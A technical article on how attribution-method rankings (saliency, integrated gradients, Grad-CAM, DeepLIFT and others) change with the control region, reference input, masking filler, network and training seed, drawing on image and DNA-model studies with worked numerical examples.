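The methods rank differently on photographs of real objects. On one of the networks in *Playing the Network Backward*, saliency puts 48.1% of its absolute attribution inside the object's outline (interval 45.9% to 50.4%), integrated gradients 51.0% (48.8% to 53.2%) and SmoothGrad 54.9% (53.0% to 56.9%). The network may use the background too, so a lower share isn't necessarily a mistake. Tests with planted noise show whether a method ignores useless features, but not whether it credits redundant ones. In the earlier example where either copy of the motif was enough, saliency gave zero to both, and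 a benchmark without redundant evidence wouldn't reveal that failure.

### Grad-CAM and the layer it explains

BAM's remaining measure takes the mean importance of the object's pixels in the object network and subtracts their mean importance in the scene network. The control is the same pixels in a network that doesn't need them to classify the image. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of any method that scores pixels, and saliency did poorly. TCAV, which scores a concept such as "dog" instead of pixels, did slightly better than Grad-CAM.

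Yang and Kim then varied how useful the dog was. They trained ten scene networks, pasting dogs into one kind of scene for the first network, two kinds for the next, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every kind of scene had them, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The importance that Grad-CAM gave the dog followed this trend closely, while the other pixel methods changed much less.

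But differences and ratios can rank methods differently. Suppose one method gives the object a mean score of 0.10 in the object network and 0.05 in the scene network, and another gives it 0.60 and 0.45. The second method has the larger difference, 0.15 against 0.05, but the first has the larger ratio, 2.0 against 1.3. Yang and Kim rescale each map to between 0 and 1, so taking differences favours methods that highlight broad areas. Grad-CAM's maps are broad, which may explain part of its lead.

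Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that Grad-CAM also has an easier task, because it usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while saliency and integrated gradients trace the output back to the pixels. When they applied every method at the same layer, the differences between some of the methods essentially disappeared.

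The tests used grids of four pictures and measured the share $m$ of positive attribution that falls on the picture of the class in question. That picture fills a quarter of the grid, so an evenly spread map scores 0.25. The conversion from the earlier section becomes $R = 3m/(1-m)$, which gives 3 for a share of 0.5 and 27 for 0.9.

In an ordinary grid, attribution outside the right picture can be correct. For example, if two pictures show different breeds of dog, fur in one can raise the score for the other. Rao and colleagues removed this possibility by changing the network so that each class score depended on only one picture. The other three pictures then serve as an unusually strict control, because they cannot affect that score and any attribution to them is wrong.

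This control can identify methods that fail outright, but it can't rank the methods that pass. Changing a disconnected pixel has no effect on the output, so its gradient is exactly zero. Saliency and integrated gradients therefore assign zero to the whole control, and $R$ is infinite for both. Grad-CAM can fail because it calculates one weight for each pattern the network detects and applies that weight across the whole grid, so a second dog in a disconnected corner may also receive attribution. Rao and colleagues checked for such errors by putting a picture of the same class in the opposite corner.

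The comparison used 2,000 maps per method for each kind of grid, on two networks. It included only pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so the results may not hold for pictures classified with less confidence.

### Rankings that change with the data and the network

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, ran 14 methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight data sets. Their control was a map of random numbers. For each image, they subtracted the random map's score on a quality measure from the method's score. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

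On small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes, most methods beat the random map on nearly every measure. Results were mixed on larger colour pictures, where Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some measures and DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients did well on others. Simple gradients sometimes did nearly as well as methods that need far more computation, which agrees with Yang and Kim's finding.

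Beating random numbers is a low standard for a method with smooth maps, for the reason given earlier about permuted scores. Gevaert and colleagues also ran more than a thousand tests at a threshold of 0.01 and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. Even if no method were better than random, we would expect about a dozen significant results.

Most of their measures remove or restore pixels and record the output, so they aren't region-to-control ratios. The closest is the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to change the classifier's answer. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP were well ahead on this measure. (Gevaert and colleagues also report a "signal-to-noise ratio", but it describes how repeatable a quality measure is when they calculate it 100 times on the same picture.)

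The ranking of DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, a closely related method that needs less computation, depended on the data. On ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of pictures by most measures. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on a majority of pictures by almost every measure.

Changing the network can also reverse a ranking. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024), a study of artificial time series, DeepSHAP scored 0.95 on a convolutional network and integrated gradients scored 0.73. On a recurrent network, which reads the series step by step, DeepSHAP scored 0.38 and integrated gradients scored 0.72. The standard deviations were at most 0.12, so the reversal isn't just noise between runs. Shapley value sampling, which adds features in random orders and averages each one's effect, scored at least 0.95 on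 all three networks tested.

### Rankings that change with the measure

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used data simple enough that every correct explanation can be listed. Some inputs feed into AND, OR, and XOR logic gates (XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true). Other inputs feed into nothing and serve as the control. They built 21 such data sets, compared 14 attribution methods, and based their main results on networks that classified every case correctly.

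One of Schwenke and Atzmueller's measures is the percentage of cases in which at least one necessary input scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. It is closer to Majdandzic and colleagues' version of the ratio, where the noise is the worst false positives, than to $R$, which averages over the control. An uninformative map would get a high percentage, which depends on the number of inputs. With two necessary and two irrelevant inputs, it would fail in five cases out of six. Schwenke and Atzmueller don't give a chance level for their data.

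They also build a simple classifier that uses the average scores as weights, and check how well it reproduces the network's predictions. The two methods that were best at locating the necessary inputs did badly on this measure, while attention and Grad-CAM did the reverse:

| Method | Cases with a necessary input below the control | Average rank for locating inputs, out of 14 | Average rank for scores as weights, out of 14 |
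| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 1.25 | 10.5 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.6% | 1.75 | 13.5 |
| Attention | 48.1% | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% | 11.0 | 2.5 |

The rankings also depended on the type of gate. KernelSHAP came second on data sets that combined AND and OR, with an average rank of 3.9, but its average rank fell to 10.3 on data sets that also included XOR. For XOR alone, the best method was feature permutation, which swaps a feature's values between inputs and measures the effect.

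Across all the measures, integrated gradients tied for first with LRP-Rollout, a way of combining the attention scores inside a transformer. Both had an average rank of 4.6, followed by attention at 5.0. The tables have no intervals, so it's unclear whether a repeat of the study would give the same order. Attention and LRP-Rollout also work only on transformers, so their averages cover different networks from those of integrated gradients.

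The logic data contain redundant inputs, which would have tested saliency's known weakness, but saliency isn't one of the 14 methods. Schwenke and Atzmueller also caution that an irrelevant input can slightly change the network's output even when every classification is correct. Some attributions that look like errors may therefore be accurate.

Choices made before scoring can also change the results. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that earlier benchmarks were inconsistent in how they processed attribution maps and in which of the model's outputs they explained. For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller used raw, absolute or positive scores, depending on which worked best on one of their own measures.

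### Are the gaps larger than the uncertainty?

Some are, but usually only for the networks in the study. The comparisons differ in what they repeated:

| Comparison | Networks | Reported uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reynolds and Pan, precision and recall | One for each measure | None |
| Yang and Kim, pasted objects | One for object labels and one for scene labels | Standard deviations, over ten sets of 100 image pairs for two of the measures |
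| Gevaert and colleagues | One per data set | P-values based on 256 pictures |
| Schwenke and Atzmueller | Hundreds | None in the tables of scores and ranks |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | One copy of each design | Bootstrap intervals over 565 photographs |

The gap between saliency and SmoothGrad on photographs is clear, since their intervals don't overlap. Saliency's lead in precision over the unsmoothed methods on the height network is also clear. On recall, saliency finds only ten fewer variants out of 400 than the smoothed methods. Reynolds and Pan also combine precision, recall and stability into one score, on which saliency gets 0.66 and the smoothed methods get 0.64. That gap has no interval, and retraining could plausibly reverse it.

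*ChaosMining* runs each experiment with five random seeds. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests methods on tables of data with known noise columns, goes further by generating a new data set and training a new network for each of four seeds. It reports the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, which is narrower than a 95% t-interval for the mean; with four seeds, that interval extends about 1.6 standard deviations on either side.

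## How does the choice of baseline change the ranking?

Changing the reference input changes the signal-to-noise ratio for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT but not for gradient saliency, so it can change how the methods rank.

Take a photograph of a dark object on a light background, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose that the object's pixels are all 0.1, the background's are all 0.9, and the model is linear, with a gradient of 1 for object pixels and 0.2 for background pixels. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so each integrated gradients score is simply the gradient times the difference between the pixel and the reference. In absolute values:

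| Method | Object | Background | $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients, white reference | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 |

Changing the reference from black to white takes integrated gradients from far worse than saliency to far better, on the same model and picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related objection that the all-zeros reference, the default in many implementations, produces scores that mix up whether a pixel matters to the model with whether it differs from zero.

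### Positions that match the reference

Integrated gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any position that equals its reference, because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, and so does DeepLIFT. For example, shuffling only the motif in TTAACACGTGGATTCA could give the reference TTAAGCTAGCGATTCA. The ten letters outside the motif are the same in both sequences, so they all score zero. If those ten letters are the control, $R$ is infinite as long as any motif letter has a nonzero score, whether the network is trained or has random weights.

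Shuffling the whole sequence causes a milder version of the problem. The dinucleotide-preserving shuffle from the earlier section, TGGACGTTCAATTACA, happens to differ from the original at five of the six motif positions but only five of the ten background positions. If a method gave the same score to every letter that differs from this reference and zero to the rest, its ratio would be (5/6)/(5/10), or 1.67, even though the scores contain no information about the model.

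Averaging over many shuffled references removes most of this chance effect, but a small bias remains. The chance that a position matches a plain shuffle equals the frequency of its letter in the sequence, so common letters score zero more often. The example has more As and Ts than Cs and Gs, while the motif is mostly C and G. On average, a plain shuffle matches 29% of the background letters and 23% of the motif letters, which would raise that method's ratio by 8%.

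In one study of plant genes, some attribution scores were zero by construction. Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, trained a network to predict how active a gene is from the DNA around its two ends. They masked the protein-coding stretches so that the network couldn't recognise families of related genes. For each sequence, they made ten references by shuffling the unmasked stretches and copying the masked ones unchanged. They used expected gradients, which gave every masked position a score of zero because it was identical in the sequence and its references.

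This was a sensible choice for their purpose, and they corrected for it by dividing the total importance at each position by the number of genes in which that position was unmasked. If they had divided by all the genes, a position masked in half of them would have appeared half as important. But the masked stretches can't serve as a control for a signal-to-noise ratio, because the denominator would be zero for any model.

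### Why completeness can shrink the control

A second effect appears when the control is a shuffled copy. By completeness, the signed scores for an input sum to

$$D = f(x) - \bar f_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\bar f_{\text{ref}}$ is the model's average output on the references. If the references are shuffles of the same sequence as the control, the model's output should be about the same on all of them, so $D$ is close to zero for the control. For the real sequence, $D$ is large whenever the model responds to something that shuffling destroys.

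Suppose the output is 4 on the real sequence and averages 0 on shuffled copies, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 references, the control's $D$ has an average size of about 0.4. A method could satisfy completeness by dividing $D$ equally among all the letters, which would give no information about where the evidence lies. Its ratio would be 4/0.4, or 10, against shuffled copies, but only 1 against the rest of the same sequence.

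Absolute values weaken this effect. Let $q$ be the smaller of two totals, the sum of the positive scores and the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. Then

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |D| + 2q$$

The $2q$ term is importance that cancels out in the signed sum, and completeness puts no limit on it. Suppose that the real sequence and its shuffled copy have the same amount of it:

| Importance that cancels, $2q$ | Total for the real sequence | Total for the shuffled copy | Ratio |
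| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 14 | 10.4 | 1.3 |

The ratio stays above 1 because the real sequence's total is at least 4, while the shuffled copy's total can be as low as 0.4. The size of the ratio depends on how much the positive and negative scores cancel, so a method with few negative scores gets a higher ratio even if it is no better at finding the motif.

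Plain gradients, unlike integrated gradients, don't have to sum to a difference in output. Suppose a shuffled copy contains CACGTC, one letter short of the motif. The output may be low, but changing the last C to G would complete the motif, so the gradient there can be large. Saliency then gives the control a high score, whereas integrated gradients has almost no difference in output to distribute. Each method correctly measures what it is defined to measure. The comparison is unfair only if we take the difference in their ratios as evidence that integrated gradients is better at locating the motif.

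A better chance level for a complete method is the ratio of a method that divides $D$ equally. This ratio is the average size of $D$ over the real sequences divided by its average size over the controls, so calculating it requires only the model's outputs. For DNA, the sum includes all four scores at each position. Some studies keep only the score of the letter present, which discards part of the total when the reference is a shuffled sequence, so completeness no longer holds exactly.

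The reference can change $D$ drastically. Han and Kim recorded the average output of their models on real binding sites, on fully masked sequences (every letter replaced by N, for unknown) and on random sequences. Subtracting these outputs gives the average total that a complete method would have to distribute if it explained the predicted probability:

| Factor | Real sequence, masked reference | Random sequence, masked reference | Real sequence, random references |
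| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | 0.201 | −0.293 | 0.494 |
| GATA1 | 0.890 | 0.658 | 0.232 |
| MAX | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.012 |
| SP1 | 0.717 | 0.746 | −0.029 |
| TBP | 0.558 | 0.796 | −0.238 |

With a masked reference, the average total attribution for CTCF is larger in absolute value on random sequences than on real ones. For MAX, switching to random references reduces the average total on real sequences from 0.841 to 0.012, although the model's average output on those sequences is 0.873. Because these are averages, the totals for individual sequences may be much larger and differ in sign.

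The same arithmetic affects comparisons between genes. Rockenbach and colleagues expected the output on their shuffled references to be close to the lowest activity the network predicts. The attribution method then has a larger difference to distribute for highly active genes, so their importance scores tend to be higher. Using inactive genes as the control for active ones would therefore give a high ratio partly because the predictions differ.

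### What tests of the reference have found

Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) made the main comparison in genomics in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*. They started from 400-letter stretches of DNA that are accessible to proteins in one of five cell types. They shuffled each stretch while preserving its dinucleotides, then put the detected motifs back in their original places. For each cell type, they trained two networks and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well attribution methods ranked motif positions above the rest of the sequence.

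DeepLIFT consistently did better with several shuffled references than with an all-zero reference or one set to the average letter frequencies at every position. Adding more shuffled references helped, but the gains tapered off after 20. The choice of reference mattered more than the choice between two versions of DeepLIFT.

Completeness can't explain this result in the way described above, because Prakash and colleagues compared positions within a single map and didn't use a separate shuffled control. But they also made the background of their sequences by dinucleotide shuffling, so the shuffled references resembled the background unusually closely. The advantage could be smaller on real DNA.

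Even with a good set of references, 20 shuffled sequences, integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input, which needs no reference. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the problem is the straight line between the reference and the input. Halfway along it, a position may be half A and half C, which does not occur in the training data. They found that the network's output at such points could be further from its output on the real sequence than its output on the reference was. Using 20 steps along the line instead of 10 made almost no difference.

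For images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three methods that differ in the path from the reference to the input. Guided integrated gradients chooses a path through pixels with low gradients, and spectral integrated gradients, the paper's own method, adds coarse structure before fine detail. The test used 500 photographs, one network and a score called DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score:

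| Method | Black image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The methods rank differently with each reference image. Integrated gradients ranks last with a black image and second with a blurred copy, and its score is nearly twice as high with the blurred copy. The top method leads by only 0.007 with the mean colour and 0.010 with the blurred copy, and the table has no uncertainty intervals, so first place in those two columns may not be reliable.

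*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tests twelve references, but for only one method, ERIG, on two image networks. At each step along the path, ERIG divides the change in output among all the pixels and gives larger shares to pixels with larger squared gradients. The localisation score is the overlap between the thresholded map and the object's outline, averaged over thresholds. SmoothGrad, which needs no reference, serves as a fixed comparison:

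| Reference | EVA-02 (transformer) | ResNet101 (convolutional) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| Mean colour | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Blurred copy | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.052 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled windows | 0.027 | 0.137 |
| SmoothGrad (no reference) | 0.104 | 0.129 |

On EVA-02, ERIG beats SmoothGrad with all five single-colour references and loses with the other seven, but on ResNet101 it wins with all twelve. A pixel-shuffled reference lowers ERIG's score by 60% on EVA-02 and slightly raises it on ResNet101, so a reference that works well for one network may be a poor choice for another. The effect of a reference also depends on the quality measure. On EVA-02, uniform noise lowers the overlap by 31% but raises the insertion score by 4.5%.

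Using the same reference for every method doesn't ensure that comparisons between them hold, although the paper argues that it does. SmoothGrad uses no reference, and the three path methods in the previous table responded to the reference very differently. ERIG's stability across single-colour references is also weak evidence that integrated gradients is stable. ERIG satisfies completeness but, unlike integrated gradients, doesn't multiply by the difference from the reference, so a pixel that matches the reference can still get a high score.

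Expected gradients depends less on any single reference, but it still requires choosing a reference distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a particle physics study in which references from background events gave more meaningful results than zeros.

### Masking is a baseline too

When a deletion test removes features, it has to replace them with other values because the network still needs an input of the same size. Papers often call these replacement values a baseline as well.

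In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking depended heavily on the filler. They also proved that the filler can change the ranking even for a linear model. Suppose a model has two features, with weights of 3 and 1 and values of 0.2 and 1. Replacing them with zero changes the output by 0.6 and 1.0, so the second feature matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. The effect of a zero filler depends on the weight times the value, while the effect of added noise depends only on the weight. For linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are therefore optimal with the zero filler, while saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal with noise.

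Insertion tests, which start from the filler and restore the most important pixels first, gave a more stable ranking. But Picard and colleagues don't consider them more reliable, because 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data. For most of the fillers they checked, the network confidently predicted a class even for a picture made entirely of filler.

The same thing happened with DNA. Han and Kim found that a fully masked sequence still scored 0.596 with their CTCF model, above the boundary for predicting a binding site. They then masked letters in order of their integrated gradients scores on 200 sequences:

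| Letters masked, out of 512 | Mean output for CTCF |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.676 |
| 32 | 0.555 |
| 96 | 0.763 |
| 128 | 0.767 |
| 512 | 0.596 |

After the first 32 letters are masked, the output rises as more are masked, and it peaks when a quarter of the sequence is masked. Masking 32 random letters lowered the output more than masking the first 32 did, to 0.401, so by this curve the attribution was worse than random. Yet the same method located CTCF's motif better than any other factor's, with the overlap of 0.586 reported earlier. Han and Kim conclude that masking replaces one signal with another that this model treats as evidence of binding.

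One recommended check is to run the model on a fully masked input before drawing any deletion curve. This takes a single forward pass, and the MAX model's score of 0.032 is low enough to pass. But passing isn't enough to show that the filler is neutral. The MAX model scores random sequences at 0.861, nearly as high as real binding sites, although only about 12% of random sequences of this length contain CACGTG. Replacing deleted positions with random letters would therefore barely lower the output for MAX. For CTCF, it would work better than masking, since random sequences score 0.303.

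Masking can also affect two models differently. Han and Kim used two DNA models, DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA. DNABERT-2 reads groups of letters called tokens, and inserting Ns breaks up the groups. Masking 100 letters of a random 512-letter sequence raises its token count from about 112 to about 253. HyenaDNA reads one letter at a time, so the count stays at 513. A deletion curve for DNABERT-2 therefore combines the loss of evidence with a change in how the model divides up the sequence.

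### Checking whether a ranking survives

To separate the effects of the reference and the control, we can change one at a time:

1. Choose one control, such as the rest of the same sequence, and keep it fixed. Calculate each method's ratio with several references, such as all zeros, letter frequencies and 20 shuffled sequences.
2. Choose one reference and keep it fixed. Calculate the ratios again with different controls.

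The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Method and reference | Control: rest of the sequence | Control: shuffled copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients, all zeros | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 shuffles | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Gradient saliency, no reference | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In the first column, integrated gradients scores below saliency with one reference and above it with the other, so the ranking depends on the reference. In the second row, changing the control raises integrated gradients' ratio from 5 to 12 and lowers saliency's, as we would expect from completeness. If dividing the output difference equally gives a ratio of 10 against the same shuffled copies, as in the earlier example, then most of the 12 does not reflect where integrated gradients assigns importance.

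The shuffles used as controls need to be separate from those used as references, and each real sequence should share its references with its shuffled copies. It also helps to report what fraction of positions in the region and in the control match the reference. Each comparison should use the same inputs for all methods, so that the paired intervals from the earlier section apply. If two methods swap ranks when the reference changes, and the gap between them is larger than the uncertainty under both references, neither is better in general, and a published ranking should name the reference along with the method.

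## What happens to the measure when the model changes?

A signal-to-noise ratio depends on the trained model as well as the attribution method, so changing the model can change the ratio even if the method, inputs and control stay the same. Majdandzic and colleagues applied gradient saliency to their 327 accurate networks, which all had a test AUROC of at least 0.97 on the same synthetic DNA. Their version of the ratio, which uses the worst false positives as the noise, averaged 0.47 for one group of networks and 2.98 for another, while the groups' average AUROCs were 0.973 and 0.981, respectively.

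The choice of activation function in the first layer explains much of this range. Some networks used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and others used an exponential function. The exponential networks had the higher ratio in all 13 pairs of groups that differed only in this choice. In the pair with the largest gap, the ratio was 0.88 with ReLU and 2.98 with the exponential.

Computing this ratio requires knowing the motif positions. For real data, Majdandzic and colleagues therefore suggest choosing networks whose high-scoring positions show the same patterns across many sequences. Their more sensitive measure of this consistency separates exponential networks from ReLU networks well. But among the 13 ReLU groups, the rank correlation between average consistency and average ratio is about zero.

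The method matters too. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested which words and positions attribution methods favour, using ten text models fine-tuned with different seeds. Different methods showed different preferences on the same model, so these preferences don't come only from the model.

### Training seeds

Han and Kim fine-tuned a DNA model several times per transcription factor and measured the chance-corrected overlap between the motif and the highest-scoring window:

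| Factor | Adjusted overlap, by seed | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | 0.569, 0.551, 0.678, 0.540, 0.503 | 0.568 |
| GATA1 | 0.491, 0.482, 0.487, 0.316, 0.271 | 0.409 |
| MAX | 0.326, 0.276, 0.276 | 0.293 |
| SP1 | −0.006, −0.022, 0.001 | −0.009 |
| TBP | −0.018, −0.022, 0.006 | −0.011 |

After three seeds, GATA1 looked like the most stable factor. Its scores with the next two seeds were at least 0.17 lower. Han and Kim say that the validation AUC stayed the same to within 0.004, but they list individual AUCs for only the first three seeds.

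GATA1's lowest score is below every score for MAX, which weakens the claim, based on single runs, that GATA1 ranks ahead of one of the positive controls. The two means differ by 0.116 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is not significant at the 5% level in a t-test with so few runs. The gap between these three factors and the other two, SP1 and TBP, is much better supported, since no run from one group scores close to any run from the other.

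For CTCF, an interval calculated within one run extends 0.019 on either side of the score. An interval of that width around the first seed's score would exclude the scores of three of the other four seeds. The nested resampling over networks and inputs described earlier would include this variation between seeds.

Selecting accurate networks doesn't stop their attribution maps from disagreeing. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared the most important features in pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class. Including less accurate networks barely changed how well the maps agreed, particularly for images.

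Correlated features are one reason for the disagreement, because a model can use either of two features that carry the same information. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of 23% of feature pairs differed among 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. The figure rose to 37% when the train-test split also varied, so a study that changes both can't attribute all the variation to the seed.

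Broad categories of features are often more stable than single features. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) trained networks to plan delivery routes, with four seeds for each design. Two seeds agreed on the most important stop about half the time, but on the most important type of feature 63% to 99% of the time, depending on the design. A ratio that averages over a region may therefore vary less between seeds than Han and Kim's score, which depends on a single best window.

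### When the model doesn't need the motif

A low ratio can be accurate if the model solves its task without the motif. Han and Kim propose a composition screen to detect such tasks before computing attributions. The screen runs the classifier on real binding sites and on dinucleotide-preserving shuffles of them. If the shuffled copies score at least as high as the originals, the task doesn't require the order of the letters, so an attribution method that correctly identifies what the model used won't find a motif.

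They also trained simpler classifiers that see only the counts of k-mers, short words of k letters, and compared the best of these with the full model:

| Factor | Full model's AUC minus best k-mer AUC | Score of shuffled sites minus score of negatives | Adjusted overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | 0.319 | 0.238 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.240 | 0.420 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.202 | 0.694 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.095 | 0.724 | −0.042 |
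| SP1 | 0.094 | 0.635 | −0.041 |

K-mer counts come closest to solving the task for SP1 and TBP, the two factors whose motifs the attribution method didn't locate. Single-letter counts aren't enough, because the negatives had about the same GC content as the binding sites, and a classifier that used only GC content had an AUC of 0.52 to 0.57. The TBP model gave random sequences a higher average score (0.983) than real binding sites (0.745), so it responds to something other than a binding site.

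But the screen shows only that a model doesn't have to use the motif. The full models for SP1 and TBP still beat the k-mer classifiers by more than 0.09, and the motif could account for some of that gap. The k-mer classifier might also use the motif itself, since CACGTG is six letters long. MAX shows that a model can respond to both composition and the motif. Its shuffled sites score far above the negatives, by a wider margin than SP1's, but the attribution method still finds the MAX motif much more often than chance.

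### Noise from random starting weights

In 2023, two groups traced part of the noise in attribution maps to the random numbers that a network starts from. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each network on the same photographs. For each photograph, they calculated the mean map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's score across the copies, and then

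$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. This ratio has no informative region and no control. It measures only how much the copies agree:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
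| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

A value below 1 means that the variation between copies is larger than what they have in common. The ResNet18 copies all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain the variation. Even maps of pure noise would score about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, because an average of 30 maps isn't exactly zero. SHAP's 0.33 is less than twice that.

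Woerl and colleagues found less noise in wider networks and more in deeper ones. Adding nonlinear layers increased the noise sharply. Giving every copy the same starting weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio for plain gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83, so other randomness in training, such as the order of the data, also contributes to the noise.

A low value doesn't make a method bad, because a method that follows the model closely will also pick up what differs between copies of the model. A high value doesn't make a method good either, since an edge detector, which ignores the network and returns the same map for every copy, would have an infinite ratio.

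For DNA, some of this noise is the part of the gradient that no training sequence constrains. The random starting weights determine this part, and subtracting the mean of the four gradients at each position removes it.

The paper that proposed this correction reports tests on four network designs, each trained 50 times on synthetic DNA with different starting weights. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs. The unconstrained part made up more than 87% of the gradient's length at 5% to 15% of positions, compared with about 6% of positions if gradients pointed in random directions. Larger starting weights made the problem worse. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it runs the network only on real sequences.

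The team did not know the motif positions in the real binding data, so they compared each map with the average map of 50 networks. This comparison can detect errors that vary between networks, but not errors that all 50 share, because those would remain in the average.

The correction also leaves noise in the other three directions. If the noise were equally strong in all four, subtracting the mean would lower its standard deviation by only 13%. Reducing the remaining noise requires another method, such as averaging maps from several networks.

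### Why averaging raises the ratio

Suppose that every feature in the informative region scores $s$ in every network, while each control score is independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean absolute value of such noise is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Averaging $k$ maps leaves $s$ unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so

$$R_1 = \frac{|s|}{\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{|s|}{(\sigma/\sqrt{k})\sqrt{2/\pi}} = \sqrt{k}\,R_1$$

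Averaging 25 maps therefore makes the ratio five times as large. Woerl and colleagues apply the same rule to their own measure and get factors of 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50.

The maps have to keep their signs until after the averaging. If we take absolute values first, positive and negative noise can't cancel, and the ratio stays at $R_1$. This matters for gradient saliency, which normally takes absolute values for each network.

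The gain is smaller if the region is noisy too, because noise inflates the region's absolute scores in a single map. With $s$ equal to $\sigma$ and the same noise in the region as in the control, averaging 25 maps raises the ratio from 1.5 to 6.3, a factor of 4.3. With no signal, scores in the region and the control shrink by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1.

Averaging maps also does little to raise the ratio when the control scores are isolated spikes. If only 1% of the control scores in each map are nonzero, with equal sizes and random signs, the spikes in different maps rarely coincide, so they rarely cancel. Averaging 25 maps raises the ratio by only about 12%.

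The most important assumption is independence. If control scores at the same position have a correlation $w$ between any two networks, the gain falls to

$$\frac{R_k}{R_1} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)w}}$$

and can't exceed $1/\sqrt{w}$ no matter how many networks we train:

| Correlation $w$ | Gain from 25 maps | Highest possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
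| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Networks with the same design and training data can easily have correlated control scores, because the networks may all respond to the same background pattern. In that case, the scores aren't really noise. The signal can also shrink. If only half of the networks use the motif, its average score across all the networks is half its average in the ones that use it.

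An averaged map describes the group of networks, so it is useful for learning about the data but may not describe the one network somebody plans to use. A comparison is also unfair if it averages maps for only some methods, since a mediocre method averaged over 25 maps could score higher than a better method that used a single map.

### Randomised weights and labels

A method that ignores the network would look perfectly stable across seeds, so we also need to check that a method's maps change when the network does. Two tests from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) do this. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer from the output backwards, or in only one layer at a time. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels. The map should change substantially in both tests.

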